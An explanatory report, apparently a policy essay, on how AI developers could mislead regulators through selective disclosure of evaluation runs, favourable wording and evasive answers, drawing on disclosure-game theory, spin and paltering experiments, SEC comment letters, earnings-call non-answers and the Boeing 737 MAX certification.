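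AI companies have published only their best scores before, on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous responses. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as they acknowledge in the paper.

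If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the highest score would overstate the model's quality by about two standard deviations. Real versions differ in quality, and a company has good reason to release the best one. But choosing the winner by the same votes that set its score inflates that score, and a fresh round of votes would probably lower it. A reader who knew about the 27 versions could have corrected for this, but the leaderboard did not disclose the policy, so most readers took the score as the result of one test.

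### When the regulator doesn't know N

Suppose the regulator in the grade example thinks the developer is equally likely to have made one run or 50, and then receives an A. Fifty runs almost always produce an A, while one run produces an A only 28% of the time, averaged over good and bad systems. The regulator should therefore raise its estimate of the chance of 50 runs to 78%, which puts its confidence in the system at 0.57. Averaging 0.82 and 0.50 equally would give 0.66, which is too high because it ignores what the A reveals about the number of runs.

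A developer that made one run and got an A deserves 0.82 but receives 0.57, while one that chose its A from 50 runs deserves 0.50 but also receives 0.57. The honest developer would like to prove that it has no other results. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) shows that a sender can do this if the reader knows the maximum number of additional experiments it can run, by running that many and disclosing them all. Even uninformative experiments would do, because they count toward the maximum and leave no room for an undisclosed bad result. AI evaluation runs have no such maximum, so a developer can't prove that it has disclosed them all, however many logs it provides.

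A sender may leave out all the bad news when the reader doesn't know how much good and bad news the sender has. Shin called this a "sanitation equilibrium", according to *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022). A reputation for thorough testing can then even count against a developer. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) considers a hedge fund manager who can leave out the early part of a track record. The manager does worse when investors expect a longer record. By the same logic, a regulator should discount ten clean runs more heavily when they come from a company that tests every day.

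Developers can respond to this suspicion by using a harder test. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) gives an example that fits a regulator well. Half of all models are safe, and the regulator approves a model only if it is at least 75% sure the model is safe. A safe model always passes the developer's test, and an unsafe one passes one time in five. If the developer ran the test only once, a pass would justify 83% confidence. But the developer runs it as many times as it can, which is twice on average, and the regulator doesn't know the exact number. An unsafe model then passes at least once a third of the time, so a pass justifies exactly 75% confidence. If the average were ten runs, the developer would need a test that unsafe models passed only one time in 21 to reach the same confidence.

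In this example the developer wins approval as often as it would if it could commit in advance to running one test and reporting it in full. Arieli and Stewart find the same under fairly general conditions. Dai and colleagues use a stricter definition of equilibrium and let the sender start with a public experiment. They find that enough uncertainty about the number of later experiments can leave the sender worse off. Both results assume the regulator knows how the test works and how often developers are likely to repeat it. An official who thinks the developer ran the test once will approve models that don't deserve approval.

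### How well does the model fit an AI developer?

The model treats results as independent draws. AI evaluation runs often share a model version, a set of prompts and a scoring method, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the 50 graded runs fall into ten batches of five, and every run in a batch gets the same grade. The developer then has only ten results to choose from, so its best A warrants a confidence of 0.60 rather than 0.50. But it could also answer a request for three results with three As from one batch. A reader who took them at face value would assign a confidence of 0.99, but they warrant only 0.60 because they repeat one result.

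Test settings are a bigger problem. In the model, the runs that a developer shows differ from those it hides only by chance. A real developer may show the runs in which a simulated attacker had ten minutes and leave out those in which it had ten hours. Knowing N would not be enough for the regulator to correct for that, because the hidden runs measure something different.

The regulator in the model also reads a single answer and then decides, whereas the European Commission can write back and ask how many runs the developer made. But knowing the number alone only prevents overconfidence. A regulator that learns it was shown the best of 50 runs returns to 0.50, and needs to see more results to improve on that.

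A request for information also has no opposing party. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) models a trial in which the jury treats selected evidence as if it were random, as a fully naive reader would. If both litigants produce evidence, the jury still reaches the decision it would make with full information. In a regulator's inquiry, usually only the developer has the results of its failed runs, so no one else can present them.

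Reputation could make a developer more candid than the model suggests. Students met a new partner each round, while a company may have to answer the AI Office for years. Arieli and Stewart point to other models in which a sender that cares about its reputation can persuade as well as if it had bound itself in advance. This works only if someone eventually finds out what the sender left out.

Even then, selection is hard to prove. Farina and colleagues note that identifying it requires either direct evidence of intent or a pattern across repeated disclosures. To look for a pattern, a regulator could compare the runs a developer submits with results the regulator later obtains elsewhere. That would require many answers, and the AI Office has only begun to collect them.

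## Can emphasis and wording mislead when every fact is true?

Experiments and company filings suggest that regulators can't ignore how developers write their answers, even when the answers are complete. The models so far leave this out by treating an answer as a set of facts that count the same wherever they appear. In those models, a regulator that receives all 50 results for the invented safeguard learns that the safeguard failed 20 times, whether the developer puts the failures in its first sentence or in Annex F.

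### A true reply to a different question

Paltering is psychologists' term for using true statements to create a false impression. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, tested it in a mock sale of land. Eighty students each played an owner whose property was worth up to $44 million for ordinary housing and more than $60 million for commercial development. The buyer, played by someone secretly working for the researchers, ran a housing firm but planned to develop this site commercially. Each owner asked the buyer directly about commercial plans. Some buyers told the truth and some lied. The rest paltered by talking about their past, starting with "We have only ever developed residential property before."

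| Buyer's reply | Owners who believed the plan was commercial | Average price owners would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| True but misleading | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The true but misleading reply worked about as well as the lie, and the small differences between them could be due to chance. Owners trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until they learned the real plan. They then rated honesty at 6.0 out of 7 for truthful buyers, 3.0 for those who misled with true statements, and 2.3 for liars.

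Asking a direct question did not protect the owners, because most didn't notice that the buyer had answered a different one. A regulator has more time to compare a written reply with its question, but having the reply in writing may not be enough. Rogers and colleagues also had 98 pairs negotiate by online chat, where the seller could reread every message. The researchers told some buyers to palter and others to answer honestly. 83% of sellers in the first group wrongly believed that the buyer planned housing, compared with 38% in the second. The chats lasted about eight minutes, so they were still much more hurried than an official inquiry.

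A fifth of the buyers in the honest group paltered anyway. Buyers in the paltering group rated their own honesty 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers they had misled rated it 2.8. The people who draft a company's reply may likewise think it candid because they checked that every sentence is true.

Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course. About half said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and a fifth said they lied outright that often. This survey needs more caution than the experiments. Harvard has accused one of the researchers, Francesca Gino, of falsifying data in other papers, which Gino denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of where the paper's data came from, three of the other four researchers say Gino was involved in collecting data only for the executives' survey, and the fourth did not know.

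### Favourable wording in medical research

Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. Boutron and colleagues (2014) tested its effect on 300 clinicians who had run trials, published them or reviewed grant applications. They chose 30 published summaries that contained spin, each from a cancer trial that had not shown the new treatment to be better on the trial's main measure. They rewrote each summary without the spin and gave every clinician one version or the other.

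Clinicians who read a summary with spin rated the treatment's likely benefit at 3.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.9 for those who read one without spin, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. The effect is modest and uncertain, since the data are consistent with a true difference of anywhere from 0.07 to 1.35 points.

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints one of the pairs, from a breast cancer trial. The original concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective as" the comparison drug, while the rewritten version concludes that it was "not more effective". Both report that the disease progressed at an 8% lower rate with treatment A, with a margin of error from 26% lower to 14% higher. But the rewritten version also adds the death rates, which were slightly worse for treatment A, and drops some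 figures that favoured it. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of omission.

In *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers' interpretation*, Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022) showed each of 297 readers, four-fifths of them students, one of four summaries of a trial of two invented drugs for back pain. In every version, Naranex did better by 1.31 points on a 24-point disability scale. The result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in two versions (*p* = 0.06) and just passed it in the other two (*p* = 0.04). One version in each pair had spin, including a flattering title, phrases such as "much better" and favourable results for subgroups of patients.

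The researchers asked readers how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that Naranex was the better drug. When the result was significant, the median answer was 7 with or without spin. When the result wasn't significant, leaving the evidence unclear, the median was 6 with spin and 1 without.

The plain version seems to have misled people too. A difference of 1.31 points with *p* = 0.06 leans towards Naranex, so a careful reader would have been unsure. Most readers instead flatly disagreed that Naranex was better, presumably because they read in the summary that the difference was not statistically significant and took this to mean there was none. This matters for AI safety because developers often want to show that something did not happen. After a small test, a developer can easily and truthfully report that "We found no statistically significant increase in harmful answers", because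 a small test will miss all but large increases. A regulator should ask how large an increase the test could have detected.

### Making a simple fact hard to read

A developer can also report a fact in full but make it hard to understand. In principle, unravelling should prevent this. If only developers with bad results wrote complicated answers, regulators would treat complexity as a sign of bad results, and every developer but the worst would write simply.

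Jin, Luca and Martin (2022), in *Complex Disclosure*, tested whether the way a true report is presented can mislead. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully, either in a simple report that gave the number itself or in a complex one that gave up to 20 numbers that added up to it. The receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for a more accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one.

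In an experiment described in Jin, Luca and Martin's 2018 draft, senders mostly reported low numbers (3 or less) in complex form and high numbers (8 or more) in simple form. For numbers in between, they used very complex reports about a third of the time. This helped senders because receivers guessed too high when the number was low or in the middle range. Players learned the true number after every round. In comparable games, receivers gradually learn from such feedback to distrust senders who withhold information, but here the mistakes persisted into the second half of the experiment.

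The draft attributes receivers' mistakes to overconfidence. Receivers said they knew that senders used complexity to hide low numbers, but they overrated their own arithmetic and so trusted their totals too much. The published version more cautiously allows that receivers may instead have been naive about why senders chose complexity. The difference matters for training officials, because a warning that developers hide bad news in complicated answers would help a naive official, but not one who already knows this and is sure they understood the answer.

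### Which number comes first

Companies listed on US stock exchanges report their results every quarter, which gives researchers thousands of documents to compare. The standard measure of profit follows generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), but many companies also publish an adjusted or "pro forma" profit that leaves out costs they consider unrepresentative. The Journal of Accountancy gives the example of a firm with $1 million in revenue, $600,000 in operating costs, a one-off gain of $300,000 and a one-off loss of $800,000. The firm can report a loss of $100,000 by counting everything, a profit of $400,000 by leaving out both one-off items, or a profit of $700,000 by leaving out only the one-off loss.

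Bowen, Davis and Matsumoto (2004), in *Emphasis on Pro Forma versus GAAP Earnings in Quarterly Press Releases*, read 1,518 releases from 253 companies and scored the adjusted (pro forma) and standard (GAAP) profit figures by position, from the headline down to the tables at the end. Companies tended to move a figure up when it had improved on the year before. Those with an adjusted profit but a standard loss gave the adjusted figure more prominence. Individual companies also changed their emphasis from quarter to quarter as their results changed, which is hard to explain if managers led with whichever measure was more informative.

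Investors seem to have responded to where the figure appeared. Bowen and colleagues ranked companies by the change in their adjusted profit from a year earlier, and by how their shares moved around the announcement. Moving from the bottom to the top of the profit ranking was associated with a rise of 30 percentiles in the share ranking when the adjusted figure was in the headline or first two paragraphs, but only 17 when it was lower down. For standard profit, the difference between the two positions was not statistically reliable.

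These are correlations, and managers may give a figure more prominence when it deserves more attention. Investors may also have good reasons to care about adjusted profit. Bhattacharya, Black and colleagues (2003) studied 1,149 releases in *Assessing the relative informativeness and permanence of pro forma earnings* and found that share prices and analysts' forecasts followed adjusted profit more closely than standard operating profit. A flattering number can be more useful, just as a developer's ten clean runs may describe its current safeguard better than all 50 runs do.

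### What the equal-prominence rule changed

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates emphasis directly. Under rules it adopted in January 2003, a company that publishes an adjusted profit must also give the closest standard measure and show how to get from one to the other. In earnings releases and filings, the company must also give the standard measure equal or greater prominence and explain why the adjusted one is useful.

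Companies had started to give standard profit more prominence before the rules existed. Between 2001 and 2002, the share of releases in Bowen and colleagues' sample that mentioned standard profit first rose from 19% to 51%, and the share with adjusted profit in the headline fell from 24% to 15%. In that period, Enron collapsed and the SEC warned that its anti-fraud rules applied to adjusted figures. Companies with more press coverage shifted further towards standard profit, which suggests that they were worried about their credibility. Part of the change may be due to how the sample was chosen, because it consisted of companies that were using adjusted profit in early 2001, and some of these would have dropped it anyway.

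The evidence on the rules is mixed. Kolev, Marquardt and McVay (2008) found that after the SEC intervened, the costs that companies left out of adjusted profit were more often temporary. But some managers appear to have adapted by classifying recurring costs as "special items", which readers expect a company to exclude. The magazine CFO reported that only about a quarter of companies that had stopped using adjusted profit gave the rules as their reason. The software company Intuit moved adjusted profit higher up its releases after the rules took effect. The CFA Institute (2007), an association of investment professionals, was still asking companies to adopt a common template for earnings releases.

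A similar rule for AI developers would need a standard measure to put beside the flattering one, as accounting already has. No official measure exists to put beside a claim like "The safeguard held twice as often as the one it replaced," so a regulator would first have to define one, such as the failure rate across all runs at fixed settings.

### Comparisons, difficult prose and quiet edits

The comparison with the old safeguard resembles a practice that Schrand and Walther (2000) found in earnings announcements. Companies were more likely to remind readers of a one-off gain from the previous year than a one-off loss. Suppose a company made $100 million last year, including $20 million from selling a building, and $90 million this year. If it mentions the sale, readers compare $90 million with $80 million and see growth. If it had instead made $80 million last year after a one-off loss of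 $20 million, it would do better not to mention the loss, so that readers compare $90 million with $80 million rather than $100 million. Both announcements are true, and both make the company appear to be growing.

Li (2008) found that companies with lower profits wrote longer annual reports that were harder to read. Managers may have been hiding bad news, but bad years can also need more explaining. Bertomeu (2023), in *Managers' Choice of Disclosure Complexity*, argues that researchers should pay more attention to the underlying business, since complicated transactions produce complicated reports. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, find that complexity does not simply fall as performance improves, and explain this with a model in which managers sometimes use complexity to inform and sometimes to obscure.

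Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018) found a way to distinguish necessary complexity from obfuscation in companies' conference calls with financial analysts. Analysts have little reason to obscure anything, so if they also use complicated language, the subject is probably complicated. Complexity in the managers' speech beyond the analysts' level is more likely to be obfuscation. Necessary complexity was associated with smaller gaps in knowledge between investors, and obfuscation with larger ones. A regulator could borrow the method by having an independent engineer describe the same safety test and comparing that description with the developer's.

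Obscure writing can also backfire. The University of Iowa's *Study finds clearly written financial statements are good* describes an experiment by Asay, Elliott and a colleague in which 203 traders read a press release written either in clear language with bullet points and tables or in dense jargon. Those who read the jargon valued the company less, even if they consulted no other source (American Accounting Association, 2017). They may have discounted the managers' promises or relied more on outside information. A regulator can discount what a developer says, but often has no outside information about the developer's tests.

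A company can also quietly change text that it repeats every year. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) compared US companies' reports with earlier reports from the same companies. Share prices hardly reacted when the reports came out, but the companies that changed their wording most tended to have lower returns in the following months. Investors had apparently missed bad news that a line-by-line comparison would have revealed. This tactic is the easiest to counter, because software can mark every difference between two versions of a document in seconds. If a developer wrote in its last report that a safeguard "prevents" an attack and writes in the new one that it "helps to prevent" it, an official should ask why the wording changed.

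### Burying a regulator in paper

Jin and colleagues note in their draft that the average annual report of a US company grew from about 30,000 words in 2000 to 42,000 in 2013, and that General Electric's for 2014 ran to more than 103,000. At 250 words a minute, General Electric's report takes about seven hours to read. If 30 developers each sent the AI Office a reply that long, one person could read them all in five or six weeks.

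Checking a developer's answer against the underlying records takes far longer than reading it. If an official spent five minutes on each of the 141,000 test records that Anthropic reportedly searched, the work would take almost seven years.

Wagner (2010), a legal scholar, argues that US administrative law encourages this kind of overload. Agencies that write rules have to consider the material that companies and others submit, and risk losing in court if they overlook a serious point. Companies don't have to read through what they submit to the agency, so they have little reason to be brief. Groups with less money may be unable to keep up and drop out, which leaves the agency to hear mainly from industry. Wagner calls the result "information capture". The European Commission has more control over an information request because it writes the questions, but asking for everything to stop companies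 from choosing what to disclose can produce the same overload.

A regulator might use AI to read a developer's answers. Yun and colleagues gave Boutron's 30 pairs of summaries to 22 language models and asked them the same question about benefit. Spin raised every model's rating by more than the clinicians' 0.7 points. When the models rewrote the summaries in plain language, the spin carried over. Yet several models recognised spin well when asked to look for it, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, classified 97% of the summaries correctly. These models date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones, so the effect may now be larger or smaller. A regulator using a newer model could still ask it to point out favourable framing before asking it for a summary.

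### Are expert readers harder to mislead?

Several of the strongest results come from people who, unlike regulators, are not experts. Students played the landowners in the paltering experiment and made up most of the readers of the back-pain summaries. The complexity game tested only arithmetic.

Experts seem to resist spin better. It raised the cancer clinicians' ratings by 0.7 points out of 10. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, it raised the ratings of 900 patients and caregivers by 1.7 to 2.3 points on the same scale, although they read news stories rather than scientific summaries. Bowen and colleagues describe two similar comparisons in finance. Frederickson and Miller found that adjusted profit changed the judgements of business students but not of financial analysts. In Elliott's experiment, non-professional investors judged a company's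 performance more favourably when its earnings release gave adjusted profit first. Analysts' judgements changed only if the release reconciled the adjusted and standard figures or reported an adjusted profit alongside a standard loss.

But spin can still mislead experts. Khanpara and Prakash (2021), in *Are physiotherapists on guard to spot spin?*, found that most practising physiotherapists who read a summary with spin did not notice it, and had moderately more confidence in the treatment than those who read a neutral version. The cancer clinicians may have sensed that something was wrong, since they rated the trials with spin as less rigorous, but they still rated the treatments as more beneficial. They were also more interested in reading the full article, and a regulator that wants to see more can demand the underlying data.

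There is little evidence on how spin affects real decisions. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, a 2017 review, found that only two of 35 reports on spin examined its effect on readers, and only one of those looked at decisions. In that study, Roest and colleagues compared journal articles about antidepressants for anxiety with the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) reviews of the same trials. Three of the 16 trials without a positive result had spin in their published articles, and the FDA had judged all three questionable or negative. The FDA's reviewers had the companies' trial data, so they did not have to rely on the articles' wording.

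## How do companies answer questions they would rather avoid?

Unlike the FDA's reviewers, most regulators have to ask for the data they want, and the first reply may not settle the matter. Two large public records from the United States show how companies respond. One contains letters from SEC staff questioning companies about their filings, and the companies' replies. The other contains transcripts of conference calls in which analysts question executives about the latest results. Researchers can compare each answer in both records with its question.

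### Letters from the SEC

SEC staff must review every listed company's filings at least once every three years. If something in a filing is unclear or may break the rules, they send the company a comment letter, usually asking for a reply within ten days. The company can explain itself, supply more information or offer to correct the filing. Staff may write again, and the review ends when they tell the company they have no further comments. Outsiders once needed a freedom of information request or a paid service to read these letters, as Wiggin and Dana's *SEC to Publicly Release Comment Letters and Responses* (2004) explains. For filings made since August 2004, the SEC publishes the whole exchange after the review closes. By May 2021 the archive held more than 338,000 letters.

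The reviewers work mostly from public material, such as the company's filings, press releases and website, according to PwC's *The SEC Filing Review Process*. They can still find problems by comparing what a company has told different audiences. *The SEC's Use of Voluntary Disclosure for the Oversight of Mandatory Disclosure* found that between 2004 and 2019 reviewers increasingly quoted conference calls in their letters about annual reports. An AI regulator could make the same comparison if a developer called a safeguard "robust" in its marketing and "experimental" in its reply to the regulator.

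Unlike the readers in the experiments on complicated answers, who had to guess, SEC staff can write back to the company. *The Readability of Company Responses to SEC Comment Letters* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) describes a study by Cassell, Cunningham and Lisic of companies' replies to SEC letters about their annual reports. They scored each reply with three standard formulas for reading difficulty, and controlled for the difficulty of the SEC's letter and the annual report, the number of comments, and features of the company and its auditor. When a reply was harder to read, staff took longer to send their next letter, and the company was more likely to end up correcting its annual report.

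Obscure writing therefore did not stop the questions, on average. It may not have caused the corrections either, because a company with a real accounting error has more to explain and more to correct. Cassell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such hidden factors. Whatever the cause, a hard-to-read reply gives a regulator reason to keep asking. The delay is a problem for the regulator, though, since a slow review may suit a developer whose model is already on sale.

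Accounting researchers generally find that companies disclose more useful information after SEC reviews. But companies can change their reports without changing their conduct. University of Kansas' *SEC comment letters improved disclosures and tax payments, study finds* (2017) describes research by Kubick and colleagues on letters about tax. When several companies in an industry received such letters, others that had received none also began to report higher tax expenses, but the cash taxes they paid did not rise. Kubick suggests they may have been trying to avoid the SEC's attention. If a regulator published its questions to one AI developer, others might likewise revise their safety reports without changing their safeguards.

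### What SEC staff ask about AI

The SEC has no disclosure rules specific to AI. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said investors "can rely on our current principles-based rules", according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. Staff therefore question claims about AI much as they would any other claim. Donohue (2026), a lawyer who advises listed companies, writes that the SEC expects such claims to be accurate and complete and to have a reasonable basis. In early 2025, the SEC settled charges against Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, over misleading statements about its main AI product.

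The lawyers Mogilevich, Ho and colleagues, in *SEC Comment Letter Trend*, looked at a sample of letters sent since 2021 and found 92 comments about AI, addressed to 56 companies. About 61% of the comments asked how a company used AI or what risks came with it, about 30% challenged unsupported claims, and 17% asked what terms such as "AI" meant, with some comments doing more than one of these. SEC staff told one company to separate what its technology could do now from what was still "aspirational". Another company had written that its software did not rely on large historical datasets, and in the next sentence that it combined live data with historical information. Staff asked it to reconcile the two statements, which they could do without access to the company's files.

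In one comment in the survey, the SEC asks a company to explain how it validated its AI and how often it does so. The survey quotes only the SEC's side, so the rest of this exchange is an invented example of how the questioning could continue. The company replies that it validates its model "regularly, in line with industry practice". "Regularly" doesn't give a frequency, so SEC staff write again and ask how many validations the company carried out last year. The company answers that it carried out two, and that the model met its accuracy target in September. Staff now know there is another result, and they ask for it in a third letter. The company replies that the model missed the target in March, before engineers retrained it, and offers to add this to its filing.

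Each new letter in this exchange follows up a gap that staff could see in the previous reply. If the second letter had asked for the latest validation result instead of the number of validations, the company could have sent the September result, and staff would have had no reason to write a third letter. Further rounds of questions help against concealment, but they help against selection only if a question happens to reveal how many results the company had to choose from.

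### When executives don't answer

Executives on a conference call have less time to prepare than a company replying to a letter, and they often decline to answer. *Non-answers during conference calls* (Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina, 2019) used software to search about two million answers given between 2002 and 2015 for phrases in which an executive openly declined. It found that executives declined to answer about 11% of questions.

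| Kind of non-answer | Example | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "We do not disclose these numbers" | 8.2% |
| Inability | "I do not know" | 3.6% |
| Postponement | "Let's discuss it after the call" | 0.2% |

An answer can fall into more than one group. Postponement is rare partly because US rules restrict companies from telling some investors what they have not told others.

Gow and colleagues built the software by having people read 1,796 randomly chosen answers and mark the non-answers. They wrote search patterns based on 1,296 of the answers and tested them on the other 500. In the test, the patterns classified 89% of the answers correctly. They caught 79% of the non-answers, but only 59% of the answers they flagged were non-answers. These rates imply that 71 of the 500 answers were non-answers, so software that never flagged anything would have been 86% accurate.

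The patterns are also easy to evade. They match "We are not at liberty to disclose that right now" but miss the same sentence with "share" in place of "disclose". They also miss executives who change the subject, as Adobe's chief executive did when asked why its software cost more in Australia. They don't detect answers that are too vague to be useful, either. *What Executives Are Really Saying When They Dodge Questions* (Overfelt, 2021) describes a Delta Air Lines executive who, when a journalist asked how many passengers the company had banned in the previous week for refusing to wear masks, replied that it was "Not a huge number, but a number."

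In a later version of the study, Gow and colleagues report that executives were more likely to decline to answer when a question was negative, uncertain or complex, or asked for more detail. Executives also declined more often when asked about performance, especially if it was poor, and about proprietary information, especially if competition was strong. In the earlier draft, questions that mentioned a product or another organisation were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get a non-answer than other questions on the same call. Because the comparison is within a call, differences in how secretive companies are can't explain it.

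Larcker told Overfelt that people tend to say less when a questioner attacks them. A regulator can easily ask neutral questions one at a time, but this may not help, since the executives might have avoided the difficult subjects however politely the analysts had asked. A regulator should be more reluctant to ask for less detail, because a company that refuses to give a number at least shows which number it wants to withhold. If the question is vague, the company can choose a comfortable answer that nobody will count as a refusal.

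Companies about to sell shares or bonds gave slightly fewer non-answers overall, presumably because they wanted investors' goodwill. But they became less willing to answer questions about future performance, where a wrong answer could lead to a lawsuit. A developer that wants to appear cooperative could likewise answer most of a regulator's questions in full and hold back only on the few that might lead to a fine.

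Executives can also influence who asks questions on a call. *Playing Favorites* (Cohen, Lou and Malloy, 2017) describes a call on which the chief executive of Sealed Air, a packaging company, took a question from an analyst who had already published her concerns, so managers presumably had time to prepare an answer. AI developers can't choose their regulator, but a written request gives them every question in advance. Matsumoto, Pronk and Roelofsen (2011) found that the question period of a call is more informative than the prepared remarks, especially when the company has performed poorly. A regulator could therefore learn more by discussing a written reply with the developer's engineers in person.

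### How investors read silence

Investors treat an unanswered question as bad news, according to a study of earnings calls from 2004 (Hollander, Pronk and Roelofsen, 2010, *Does Silence Speak?*). In a later study of 1.2 million answers, *Analysis of earnings calls*, Wöbbeking finds that a company's share price falls shortly after its executives dodge questions or give muddled answers, and that protection against a further fall becomes more expensive. Liang and Carrasco Kind (2025), in *How do managers' non-responses during earnings calls affect analyst forecasts*, find that share prices become more volatile after non-answers and that the gap between buying and selling prices widens.

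This fits the unravelling argument better than the laboratory games did, perhaps because investors get the repeated feedback that regulators lack. They follow many companies and usually find out within months how each one has done. However, the market evidence does not isolate the effect of non-answers, because companies in trouble may face harder questions and also lose value for other reasons. Wöbbeking's explanation is also weaker than full unravelling, since investors may mark a share down simply because a non-answer leaves them more uncertain.

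### Can software spot an evasive answer?

A language model can compare an answer with the question, which a search for stock phrases can't do. *EvasionBench* (Ma, Lin and Yang, 2026) sorts executives' answers into direct answers, which address the question; intermediate answers, which give related information but avoid the point; and fully evasive answers, which ignore or refuse the question. Ma and colleagues trained a small model on 84,000 answers labelled by larger models and tested it on 1,000 labelled by a person. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, it scored 92 on fully evasive answers but only 80 on intermediate ones. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did about equally well, and newer models may do better.

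People also find the intermediate group hard to label. A second person labelled 100 of the answers and disagreed with the first on 11, ten of which involved the intermediate group.

About half of the small model's 152 mistakes were direct answers that it marked as intermediate, many of which contained cautious wording such as "We do expect it to occur soon". The opposite mistake matters more to a regulator. Sometimes an executive answered an analyst's "how much" question by listing specific actions without giving a number, and the model tended to mark these answers as direct because they were so specific. If a regulator asked how often a safeguard had failed, a developer could list every improvement it had made since, and the software might not flag the answer.

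The test also makes the detector look more reliable than it would be in use, because a third of the test answers were fully evasive. If a detector catches 92% of the fully evasive answers in the test and 92% of its flags are correct, it wrongly flags about 4% of the other answers. At the same rates, in a batch of 1,000 answers that includes 100 fully evasive ones, it would flag 92 correctly and about 36 wrongly, so more than a quarter of its flags would be false. This is good enough to help an official decide what to read first, but not to support a fine. Ma and colleagues warn against using the results as the only evidence for legal or regulatory action.

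Results for political interviews are similar. Politicians give clear replies to only 39–46% of questions in televised interviews, according to earlier research cited in *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026). Teams in the SemEval-2026 Task 6 contest built software to sort answers from interviews with US presidents into clear replies, ambivalent replies and clear non-replies. The best of the 41 entries scored 0.89 out of 1 and the median score was 0.72, according to *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026).

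Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lie to me*, tested whether evasive answers on earnings calls predict that a company will file its accounts late. They used 1,039 calls, 212 of which came before the company gave notice that it would file late. A language model checked up to eight exchanges from each call against 45 yes-or-no items, such as whether the manager had refused to answer. The results hardly predicted late filing. Given one call of each kind, the checklist would rank the late filer as riskier 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

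Software that analysed the sound of the calls reached about 85%, but this doesn't show that executives' voices reveal evasion, because the length of the call alone reached 71%. The two sets of recordings may also have differed in ways unrelated to evasion, since Chen and Zhang collected captions for every call that came before a late filing or a restatement, but for only some of the others. The poor result for text is also inconclusive, because a company can file late without having been evasive, but it suggests that officials should not infer much about a developer's safety record from a few evasive sentences.

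In the invented safeguard case, even a perfect detector of evasion would miss the selected answer, because a developer that sends ten clean runs has answered the request directly and with exact results. The software would be more likely to flag a developer that sends only six runs, although the regulator would learn more from that reply.

### What an AI regulator can borrow

The European Commission can already ask follow-up questions. It can also ask developers to follow the format that companies such as Walmart have used in replies to the SEC, repeating each comment and writing the answer directly below it. This would make it harder for a developer to answer a slightly different question unnoticed, as the buyers did in the paltering experiment.

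Publishing the replies would be harder to copy, because full replies about AI safeguards could reveal trade secrets or help attackers, and developers might be less candid if they knew that rivals would read them. The Commission could instead publish its questions and keep the replies confidential. Other developers would then know what to prepare for, and outside researchers could point out what the Commission had forgotten to ask.

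SEC staff also have help that an AI regulator lacks. They can cite the accounting standard when a company's reply departs from it, and an independent auditor has already examined the annual accounts they read. An outside auditor could confirm that an AI developer had reported a test correctly, but with no agreed standard for safeguards, the auditor could not say whether the developer had chosen the right test.

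Investors also have the advantage of being able to sell without proving that an executive was hiding something, and the falling share price penalises the company within hours or days. A regulator can't fine a developer on suspicion or avoid the risk by selling, but it can use suspicion to decide where to look. Article 92 allows the Commission to test a model when a developer's answers are insufficient, so the Commission could start with the models whose developers left the most questions unanswered.

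## What did regulators of aircraft and driverless cars fail to learn?

Letters and call transcripts seldom show what a company's staff knew when it answered a regulator. After two Boeing airliners crashed and a driverless Cruise car dragged a woman along a San Francisco street, investigators obtained the companies' internal records. Outsiders can now compare what each company told its regulators with what its employees had written.

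### How Boeing described its new software

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, is an older Boeing design with larger engines. Their size and position made the nose tend to rise in certain manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a sensor set off MCAS repeatedly. The pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died in the crashes.

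Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX after a few hours' training on a computer or tablet. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the minimum training on a scale from A to E, and Boeing aimed for level B or lower. A higher level could have required sessions in a full-flight simulator. Boeing estimated that it saved $243.6 million by avoiding these sessions, according to the Justice Department's 2021 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, in which Boeing accepted a statement of the facts.

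*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites the minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting about how to present MCAS, a function that moves the stabiliser. Employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They planned to use the name internally, but "externally we would communicate it as an addition to Speed Trim", an existing system that also moves the stabiliser. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to do certification work on its behalf agreed to the plan.

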